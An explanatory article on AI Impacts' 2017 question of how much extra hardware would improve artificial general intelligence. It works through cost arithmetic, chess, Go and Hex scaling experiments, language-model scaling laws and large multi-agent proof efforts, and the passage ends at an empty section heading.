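# AI Impacts on how much extra hardware would improve artificial general intelligence

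## The question AI Impacts asked, and why the measure of performance matters

In a short web page dated 28 December 2017, the research group AI Impacts asked how much marginal hardware would improve the performance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is artificial intelligence able to do the range of intellectual work that humans do. Marginal hardware is extra computing hardware added to such a system while its algorithms stay roughly the same. The size of the improvement affects how quickly machines might go from matching people to far outdoing them, and at what expense.

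Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry, and the group now works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It runs large surveys, including one in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 AI researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Grace (2022) describes the group's website as a library of best-guess answers in which big questions branch into smaller ones, and says that many of the branches are very incomplete. The page on marginal hardware is one of the incomplete ones, and the group begins it by saying that it does not know the answer.

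### What changes and what stays the same

In *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), AI Impacts supposes that a general AI runs on a quantity of hardware, h, and produces measurable performance, p. It asks how p changes when h grows and the algorithms stay approximately the same. Returns are superlinear if doubling h more than doubles p, linear if it exactly doubles p, and sublinear if it less than doubles p.

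Many other things make AI better or cheaper, and they are easily mistaken for an answer to AI Impacts' question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. This lowers the price of h but doesn't change the relation between h and p. Better software does change that relation, because the same h then yields more p. Published figures on falling AI prices usually combine the two effects. For example, *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but this reflects some mixture of market forces, better hardware and better algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of marginal hardware.

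Producing a model takes computation (training compute), and so does each use of the finished model (run-time compute, also called inference compute). Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. AI Impacts wrote of an AI that "can be run" on h, which most naturally means run-time compute. A larger training run produces what is, for practical purposes, a different piece of software, even if the training algorithm is the same. The 2017 text does not distinguish between training and run-time compute, though two months later, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts separated searching for a design, training a system and running it.

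Using more computation to run a model can partly substitute for using more to train it, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives examples of the first: a game program can explore more continuations before it moves, and a language model can write out its reasoning or make many attempts at a problem. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives figures for GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, a model trained with about 10^24 operations had to produce 1.6 million tokens (word fragments). A model with ten times the training needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. So "more hardware" can mean a better model or a longer run of the same one, and an estimate for one does not apply to the other.

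### The argument about cost

AI Impacts gave no formula, but a power law illustrates its reasoning. Suppose performance p is proportional to h^a, where h is the amount of hardware. The exponent a is above 1 for superlinear returns, 1 for linear and below 1 for sublinear. The unit of p is one person's performance, and the unit of hardware cost is one person's wage.

Suppose the first human-level software needs so much hardware that matching one human's performance costs four wages. An employer would then hire a person instead. Now let a = 1.25 and multiply the hardware by k. The cost rises to 4k wages and the performance to k^1.25 humans. These are equal when k^0.25 = 4, so k = 256. At that scale the machine costs 1,024 wages and performs like 1,024 humans. Anyone who can pay for it gets as much performance per wage as from human workers, even though a machine that performs like one human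 still costs four times as much as a person. If the hardware doubles again, the machine becomes cheaper than human labour, costing 2,048 wages for the performance of about 2,435 humans.

AI Impacts thought that human-level efficiency at turning dollars into performance might come early, in the sense that it would appear first in a very large machine. Its example was hardware that costs a thousand times as much as a human and performs a thousand times as well.

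If a is below 1, adding hardware raises the cost of each human's worth of work. At a = 0.8, 256 times the hardware still costs 1,024 wages but does the work of only about 84 humans, so each human's worth costs about twelve wages instead of four. No amount of extra hardware brings that down to one wage. Using less hardware would in theory, since a machine with 1/1,024 of the hardware would do 1/256 of a human's work for 1/256 of a wage, but 1/256 of a general intelligence may not be useful. At exactly a = 1, the cost stays at four wages per human at every size, and employers have to wait for cheaper chips or better software.

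AI Impacts also considered the opposite situation, in which the first roughly human-like software needs little hardware, so its owners could scale it up at once. If the hardware needed to match one human costs one human wage, 64 times as much hardware would perform like about 181 humans at a = 1.25 and about 28 at a = 0.8. The group described an entity 64 times as costly as a human "yet almost incomparably better at thinking", and gave this as one reason some people expect fast progress from subhuman to superhuman intelligence.

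| Exponent a | Performance of 64 times the hardware, if one human's worth is the starting point | Size at which cost matches human wages, if one human's worth costs four wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 28 humans | never, by scaling up |
| 1 | 64 humans | never, by scaling up |
| 1.1 | about 97 humans | about 4.2 million wages |
| 1.25 | about 181 humans | 1,024 wages |
| 1.5 | 512 humans | 64 wages |

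The right-hand column is extremely sensitive to a. As a rises from 1.1 to 1.25, the machine that reaches parity shrinks from the size of a small country's payroll to that of a mid-sized company's. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring the exponent for general intelligence that precisely in advance.

The scaling-up story also depends less on superlinear returns than it seems to. If the first human-level software needs hardware costing only a hundredth of a wage, then 64 wages pay for 6,400 times as much hardware as it needs, and even at a = 0.8 the result performs like about 1,100 humans. The gain is this large because the initial hardware cost is so low. This is close to what forecasters call hardware overhang, in which enough hardware for many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is developed.

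### When hardware would match a human on price

Six days earlier, in *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts had approached the question of how many human wages it will cost at first to get one human's performance. It defined human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain, at no greater cost. It priced a human at very roughly $100 an hour. Computers last around three years, so a buyer with the same budget could spend $2.6 million up front. The group estimated that the brain performs between 1 and 34 × 10^16 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), so human-level hardware would have to provide at least 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOPS per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOPS per dollar.

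The waiting time is T = log_R(H/C), where H is the human standard, C is current hardware and R is the factor by which hardware improves each year. With R at 1.16, the slow end of the group's range, T runs from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. After repeating the calculation with probability distributions, AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware had already arrived, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. It said that it was not confident in these figures, and the wide ranges of the inputs justify that caution.

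At $2.6 million of hardware per wage, the 1,024-wage machine in the cost example would cost about $2.7 billion. If chips improve by 49% a year, the price of one human's performance falls from four wages to one in about three and a half years, even without scaling up. At 16% a year, this takes a little over nine years. In this example, then, superlinear returns give whoever has billions to spend a head start of several years.

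However, the timeline assumes software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, had already argued that programmers can often get the same behaviour from good software on little hardware or from poor software on a lot of it. The first human-level AI might therefore use far more hardware than a brain, or far less, so both of the starting points above remain possible. In a blog post that April, Grace (2015) noted that, by the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation, brain-equivalent hardware became cheaper than a human paid $100 an hour in about 2009. If hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, the robot revolution would already have been under way.

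### What p measures

All of this arithmetic depends on performance being a quantity that can double. AI Impacts recognized this weakness and gave a hypothetical example in which each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. Six doublings, or 64 times the hardware, would add 120 points. Measured in IQ, the returns are logarithmic and rather poor, since the sixth doubling takes 32 times as much new hardware as the first and adds the same 20 points. But suppose also that a mind 20 points above the smartest human can succeed in areas of science where thousands of scientists have made no progress. Measured in discoveries, one doubling then achieves what no number of additional scientists could, and no exponent describes the increase because it starts from zero.

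A commenter on the original AI Impacts post objected to IQ as the measure and proposed, without citing a source, that every 30 points roughly doubles a person's effectiveness at learning and processing information. The result depends heavily on this conversion. At 30 points per doubling, a gain of 120 points makes a mind 16 times as effective on 64 times the hardware, which is sublinear (a = 2/3). At 10 points per doubling, the same gain on the same hardware makes it 4,096 times as effective, and a is 2. An IQ of 220 also has limited meaning, because psychologists fix the scale by ranking people, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A score 120 points above the average is eight standard deviations out, rarer than one person in a thousand trillion, so test-makers have no one to calibrate it against.

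"Performance equal to a thousand humans" has a similar problem. The phrase is clear for work that divides into separate pieces, such as translating letters, where it means the number of letters a thousand translators get through. But the owner of a human-level system can do such work by running copies of it, and 64 copies on 64 times the hardware do the work of 64 people. Returns are then at least linear, whatever happens when someone builds one bigger system, and an owner who got only the work of 28 humans shown in the table would have done better to run copies. Superlinear returns would matter most for problems like a hard proof or a new physical theory, but for these a thousand humans is not a fixed amount of performance. The amount depends on which thousand people they are and whether they can work together, and a thousand average mathematicians may never find what one exceptional mathematician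 finds in a year.

Money is the obvious substitute, but it also works badly. AI Impacts pointed out in *Human-Level AI* (2014) that a company may pay more for a machine than for a person, and that by this standard a microscope might count as superhuman. Even p = 1 is less definite than it looks. Grace noted in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that by the time a system had every human skill, it would be far beyond human level in many of them, as computers already are in arithmetic. AI Impacts concluded that the question has to be about "metrics that matter to us", but did not say which metrics those are.

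### The evidence the group named and did not review

AI Impacts listed four kinds of evidence that seemed promising:

- how existing software, especially AI for narrow tasks, performs as it gets more hardware;
- the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans;
- the relation between intelligence and brain size relative to body size across animal species;
- tasks that were infeasible on less hardware and become possible with more.

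AI Impacts reviewed none of this evidence and said it had not investigated the question. It added that it had not looked at the literature on either kind of brain evidence. For newly feasible tasks, it suggested talking to researchers who had lived through earlier increases in hardware.

Almost three years before the 2017 page, the group had already proposed ways to study the part of the question that concerns software. *Research topic*, an agenda from February 2015, listed projects to measure how much marginal hardware and marginal software each improve AI, with estimates of the hours required and a rating out of ten for the value of the result. The most ambitious, estimated at 2,000 hours and rated nine, would have a present-day AI researcher work on a problem from the 1980s using 1980s hardware, so that any gain over the original results would be due to better software. Twenty hours of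 interviews with researchers were rated seven. A 100-hour project, rated eight, would collect existing results in which the same program ran on different amounts of hardware, calculate the gain per doubling of hardware, and then estimate how much of a field's long-run progress came from hardware. The agenda gave Go as an example and credited a 2013 report by Grace with having done some of this work. The 2017 page includes none of that report's data.

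AI Impacts cautioned that estimates of the kind sought in the 100-hour project become less valid over larger differences in hardware, because programmers generally have to design software to use a given amount of hardware. An exponent that holds over two or three doublings may not hold over the six from one human's worth of hardware to 64, or the eight that lead to the machine costing 1,024 wages.

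## Chess, Go and Hex: how playing strength grows with computation

Game-playing programs provide the cleanest evidence of how existing software performs on more hardware, the first kind of evidence that AI Impacts listed. An experimenter can play a program against a copy of itself, give one copy twice as much computing time, and count the wins. This has the same effect as doubling the processor's speed, and the algorithm stays the same.

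### From Elo points to odds

Chess players and programmers measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, the odds that the stronger player wins are 10^(d/400) to 1. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, and a 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show how to turn this into a power law like the one in the cost example. They assign each player a strength so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that the first beats the second. Elo is then 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. If doubling the hardware doubles a program's strength, the new version has two-to-one odds of beating the old one, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 400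 × log10(2), or about 120 points. So the odds of winning grow superlinearly with hardware if each doubling adds more than 120 Elo, and sublinearly if it adds less. The exponent a is the Elo gain per doubling divided by 120, or the gain per tenfold increase divided by 400.

A program that gains exactly 120 Elo points with every doubling of hardware has linear returns by this test, although its Elo rating grows only with the logarithm of its hardware. As before, the result depends on the choice of measure, but odds are at least a quantity that can double.

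Draws weaken the test because Elo counts a draw as half a win. When draws are common, the formula gives the ratio of points scored, which can be very different from the ratio of wins to losses. Schröder (2021), in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, played the leading chess program Stockfish 14 against itself for 1,000 games, with two seconds a move for one copy and one second for the other. The copy with two seconds won 133 games, drew 841 and lost 26. Doubling the time gained 37 Elo, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. Without the draws, the copy with more time won five times as often as it lost, and the exponent is about 2.4. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, replied that the gain might be a hundred Elo or more if the games began from seriously unbalanced positions, which produce fewer draws.

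For top chess programs, whether playing strength is classed as growing superlinearly or sublinearly with computation can depend on how one counts a draw. The test works better for weaker chess programs, for Go, where draws are rare, and for Hex, where they are impossible.

### The experiments Grace collected

Grace (2013) gathered the chess and Go evidence available at the time in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, mainly to separate the contributions of hardware and software. The oldest experiment dates from the 1970s, when Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program BELLE against each other. The versions differed only in how many levels they searched, where each level is one move by one side. Between ratings of about 1,400 and 2,000, each extra level added around 200 Elo. Grace cites an estimate that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. Six times is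 about 2.6 doublings, so BELLE gained roughly 77 Elo per doubling, an exponent of 0.64. Above 2,000 points and seven levels, the gain per level shrank.

For the chess programs of the 2000s, Grace inferred from one set of ratings that doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 Elo points. The effect of doubling a processor's speed was harder to estimate. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its rating list to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. After subtracting the likely effects of the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed. Players on chess forums usually estimated that doubling the speed added 60 points.

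Adding processors improves play less than an equivalent increase in processor speed, because a program loses some efficiency when it divides its search. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that giving an older version eight times the thinking time added 218 Elo, while running it on eight parallel threads added 179. Most extra hardware today comes as more processors, so experiments that double the thinking time slightly overstate the gain from extra hardware.

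The Go results came from programs that choose a move by playing out many random continuations of the game. One experiment varied the number of playouts the program Pachi could run per move. Another, in 2008, used MoGo, then among the best programs, and the much weaker FatMan. The experimenter started MoGo at 64 playouts and FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equally strong, and then doubled both repeatedly. All three programs gained less with each doubling. MoGo and FatMan gained about 100 Elo per doubling, which corresponds to an exponent of a little over 0.8, so a program in the middle of the range beat a copy with half the computing power about 65% of the time. Pachi gained less on clusters of computers without fast shared memory than on a single machine.

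Grace concluded that hardware could account for about half of past progress in both games, and called the chess estimates very noisy. By a rough calculation, hardware's share in chess could be anywhere from under a third to over three quarters. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo a year for four decades. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware supplied 15 of those 50 points at 30 Elo per doubling, or 38 at BELLE's 77 Elo per doubling. Across all six fields in the report, software gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated this range "with low confidence".

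### Diminishing returns in a single program

Later tests measured one chess program over a much wider range of hardware. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, and measured how much playing strength it lost at each step. Hippke's plot also includes a similar series that someone else ran with the program Houdini 3. The table shows both series, from the least hardware to the most.

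| Positions examined per move, before and after doubling | Houdini 3, Elo gained | Stockfish 8, Elo gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | – |
| about 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| about 8,000 to 17,000 | 237 | 201 |
| about 17,000 to 34,000 | 208 | 277 |
| about 34,000 to 68,000 | 179 | 86 |
| about 68,000 to 137,000 | 156 | 175 |
| about 137,000 to 273,000 | 136 | 53 |
| about 273,000 to 546,000 | 134 | 67 |
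| about 0.5 to 1 million | 115 | 108 |
| about 1 to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| about 2 to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| about 4 to 9 million | – | 20 |
| about 9 to 17 million | – | 14 |

Returns are linear in odds when each doubling of computation adds about 120 Elo. Houdini's returns are superlinear until the doubling from about half a million to a million positions per move, where its gain falls below 120 Elo. Its exponent is 2.5 at the first doubling and about 0.65 at the last. Stockfish 8's gains are more erratic, but all of those above 137,000 positions per move are under 120 Elo. Stockfish gained an average of 117 Elo per doubling over twelve doublings, which is almost exactly linear, but this average is a poor guide to any particular doubling because the exponent falls from 2.8 at the fewest positions per move to about 0.1 at the most.

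The figure of 14 Elo comes from 100 games. Even if 85% were draws, the standard error would be about 13 Elo, so this one match isn't enough to distinguish a small gain from none. The Stockfish project advises playing tens of thousands of games to measure differences between programs this strong. The steady decline over the preceding steps is better evidence than the last number alone.

The steep end of the curve is also in some doubt. According to a reply under Hippke's post, developers mostly test Stockfish in fast games at a few million positions per move, and nobody tunes it for much less. If so, part of the huge gain at the bottom comes from bringing Stockfish closer to the amount of hardware it was designed for.

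The more recent measurements in *Useful data* come from matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. When version 14's time rose from 240 to 480 seconds a game (plus a small allowance for each move), version 17's lead fell by 42 Elo in games from unbalanced openings but by only 12 in games from ordinary ones. The wiki page therefore gives a second measure that depends much less on the openings. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the measure compares the pairs each side wins, with extra weight for winning both games. On this measure, doubling version 14's time multiplied its odds by 3.0 with one set of openings and by 3.4 with the other, an exponent of about 1.6 to 1.7. In faster games, doubling the time from 40 to 80 seconds multiplied the odds by about four, so returns diminished on this measure too but were still superlinear.

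In *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), the gain in chess strength from each doubling of search showed no clear decline. Alsakka kept a small neural network fixed and varied only the number of simulations, or lines of play, that a search explored before each move. The first 800 simulations added 286 Elo to the network's unaided play. Each doubling after that, up to 12,800 simulations, added around 55 to 60 Elo, an exponent of just under 0.5. The margin of error on each rating was between 76 and 115 points, so the study could have missed a gentle decline. Making the network 1.4 to 2 times larger produced no gain distinguishable from noise.

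### Hex and the lottery model

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones chose Hex because changing the board's size changes how hard the game is. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself with the help of a search. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other, and found the best rating for each amount of training compute.

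Between random play and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. This is 150 Elo per doubling, an exponent of 1.25, and the game has no draws to complicate the estimate. By coincidence, the same exponent let the 1,024-wage machine match human workers on cost. But these gains came from training compute, through larger networks as well as longer runs, and not from run-time compute.

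Jones also tested how far run-time compute could replace training compute on the 9×9 board by letting trained models search between 1 and 512 positions before each move. A model with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. If ten times the training is worth 500 Elo, then so is fifteen times the search, or about 128 Elo per doubling of run-time compute, which is very slightly better than linear. This holds only over the middle of the range, since each model's rating flattens at both ends. Jones had not expected run-time compute to substitute for training compute so well, and suggested that it does because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

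Jones summarized the training result as follows: a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. Jones compared this to a lottery, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, the first player has the highest number with probability 200/300. In this lottery, the odds of winning always equal the ratio of compute, so the exponent is exactly 1 at every scale. Jones suggested that each program may have a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins.

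The lottery is a useful baseline because it describes what an owner could get by running many independent copies and keeping the best answer, if someone can recognize it. Superlinear returns would mean that one bigger system does better than that. The Hex results suggest that it does. Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data, which means a player with double the compute wins about 70% of games, compared with two thirds in the lottery. Jones cautioned that the resemblance to the lottery might be luck.

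Neumann and Gros then trained AlphaZero programs on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found an exponent of 0.55 for training compute in both, or about 66 Elo per doubling. These returns were clearly sublinear, whereas the same learning method had superlinear returns in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain why their exponent was so much lower, but suggested that the choice of game or the design of the networks might be responsible, since Jones had varied the number of layers and they had not. Draws, which both of their games allow, may also contribute.

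### Comparing programs from different years

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and of Go programs since 1990, with the computing power each used. A tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling, an exponent of 0.6. Differences in computing power accounted statistically for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

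The 88% doesn't contradict Grace's estimate that hardware supplied about half of the progress in chess, because the two figures measure different things. The later programs had better software as well as faster computers, so fitting a line to their ratings counts any software improvement that came with faster hardware as an effect of the hardware. In Go, for example, programmers adopted a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006, and in 2008 the makers of MoGo combined it with supercomputers. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They argue that the causal link is real because engineers in these fields have tested it directly. That is true, but the tests don't establish that the effect is 242 points.

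Stockfish 8 gained only 14 to 35 Elo per doubling of computation at the top of its range, whereas the historical line across chess programs rises by 73 Elo per doubling for six decades. This is probably because programmers kept rewriting their software to suit the hardware they had, so no program had to run for long in the range where extra computation added little. AI Impacts asked about extra hardware with roughly the same algorithms, so the flattening single-program curves are the better guide to its question. The historical line is more useful for forecasting what a company would gain from more hardware and a few years of programming.

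### Perfect play and practical value

Once a program plays a game perfectly, more hardware cannot improve its play, a limit that most work does not have. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until the programs were within about 10 Elo of a perfect solver, then levelled off. Jones's best Hex programs reached the same limit. Each step up in board size in Hex multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven and added 500 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play. Harder games therefore leave more room for hardware to help. Top chess programs often draw with each other, which may mean that they are approaching the limit in chess. If so, their small gains reflect the game as much as the hardware. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for scientific research, or how far below any such limit people are.

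Odds of winning are also a poor measure of usefulness. Someone who wants to learn chess gains almost nothing when an already superhuman program doubles its odds against its predecessor, but a trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit. Thompson and colleagues included some fields where performance has more direct practical value. In US weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. At the oil company BP, the same increase was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of exploratory offshore drilling, after adjusting for the depletion of easier sites. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so if the relation is causal, extra hardware was worth a great deal to BP even though its returns were logarithmic.

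## Language models: more training, longer reasoning and more agents

A language model writes answers, code and proofs by repeatedly predicting the next token. Its owner can use extra hardware to train a larger model, give the same model more compute to reason about each answer, or run more copies that work together. Longer reasoning and extra copies leave the model unchanged, so they fit the question AI Impacts asked in 2017, which was about adding hardware while keeping the algorithm the same. Training a larger model fits that question only if the training method counts as the algorithm.

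### What a larger training run does

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. They measured error as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. This error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so doubling compute cut it by about 3.4%.

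Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network (its parameters), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can double it by multiplying both N and D by about 1.4. This removes about a tenth of the error above 1.69. For the team's model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula implies that doubling the compute would raise the typical probability of the correct next token from 14.4% to 14.8%.

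The formula gives the effect on average prediction error, not on useful work, so this change may matter more than it sounds. Ability also depends on more than compute. Chinchilla did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, although the two used about the same training compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) provides a more practical measure. It rates software and reasoning tasks by how long they take skilled people. The length of the tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year over roughly the same period. If compute had caused all of the improvement, the exponent relating task length to compute would be about 0.74. This is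 probably too high for hardware alone, because developers also improved their algorithms and data, just as chess programmers rewrote their software between generations of computers.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive models from each of two developers and found that the later ones solved harder problems and solved them more consistently. But the later models differed in more than their training compute, so this comparison doesn't give an exponent either.

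### Longer reasoning with a fixed model

Researchers can measure the effect of run-time compute much more cleanly, because they can change a finished model's budget without changing the model. McFadyen's team, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six models far more tokens than these tests usually allow. The models could submit an answer, revise it and submit again. When a model ran short of room for its earlier work, it summarized that work and continued from the summary. The last column of the table converts the average gains to a common scale.

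| Test | Token budget, usual limit to new limit | Gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
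| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small mostly because the budget increased only a little. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. The average gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the sample had only twelve problems and the gains varied widely between models.

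If a score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in cost, it forms a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic cost axis, which is easy to mistake for steady progress at a steady price. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points and a score of 40% costs $1 a problem. A score of 50% then costs $10, 60% costs $100 and 70% costs $1,000, so the last 10 points cost a hundred times as much as the first 10.

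### Repeated attempts and the need for a check

Much of the benefit of run-time compute comes from repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k. Ten attempts give a 9.6% chance, 100 give 63%, and 300 give 95%. Doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance while it is small, but adds almost nothing once success is close to certain.

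A test contains problems with many different success rates. If these rates are spread evenly over several powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of solved problems. The average score then follows a straight line on the logarithmic axis, even though the curve for each problem bends.

In the 1% example, the owner gets the full benefit only if something, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests, can pick out the correct answer. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, the first answer it accepts is right only about half the time, however many attempts the model makes. With no checker, the owner could choose the most common answer, but that fails whenever the model gives some particular wrong answer more than 1% of the time.

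On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it was not. Even the 9-point gain reflects lenient scoring, since they counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. Splitting the same total budget into ten separate runs raised the success rate there from 42% to 61%, again counting any correct answer. The same split raised FrontierMath scores by less than three points, and only when the total budget was around 9 to 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, ten short runs did worse than one long run. Even at the full budget, some of the newest models did better with one long run.

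Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, used Elo ratings, the same scale as in the chess and Hex experiments, to compare longer runs with repeated attempts. They gave four AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A program scored every solution, and the agent whose best solution so far had the better score won the comparison.

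Their baseline is repeated independent attempts, which work like the lottery that Jones used to explain the Hex results. Liu's team proved that such attempts gain a linear 120 Elo per doubling for any continuous distribution of scores. Within a single run, several of the four agents beat this rate at smaller budgets by learning from feedback on their earlier solutions, but all four were below it at the largest budgets.

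The owner can avoid some of this decline by restarting the agent. On a puzzle about packing shapes together, one agent fell below the baseline at 38 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens among three separate runs did better than one long run by 264 Elo (odds of about 4.6 to 1) and better than ten short runs by 355 Elo. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then mostly refines it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports similar behaviour in an agent assigned to improve another model by further training. On simple mathematics problems, about 90% of the gain came in the first half of the agent's token budget. On harder tasks, the agent used extra tokens to refine its original strategy but did not find a better one.

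Unlike the agents, the leading human contestants in seven programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days gained more Elo from later doublings of time than from earlier ones. The comparison includes only people who finished near the top, which probably exaggerates late improvement, and it measures their effort in hours instead of tokens. Still, it suggests that the decline in agents' gains is due more to the limits of current agents than to the problems. An AGI that kept learning during a long task might gain much more from extra run-time compute than today's agents do.

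### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the best-known use of many agents. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens.

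OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at public prices for its model GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million at the same prices.

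OpenAI reported no smaller run on the same problem, so the result shows what a very large run achieved but not how much the last 9,000 agents added. Perhaps 1,000 agents would have found the proof in the same time, or in a month, or never. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run, and its staff passed useful ideas between groups, so neither the software nor the human help stayed constant.

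OpenAI did report a smaller effort on a related problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can also break down, in this case with no outside force. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. The ratio doesn't measure returns to hardware, because the problems are different and OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

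Anthropic, another leading AI developer, has come closer to repeating one task with more agents. In September 2026, dozens of its agents took 11 days to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents later did it in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, with a third as many tokens. But these agents ran a different model and began with 47 supporting results from the earlier proof, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the larger number of agents.

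### Experiments that vary the number of agents

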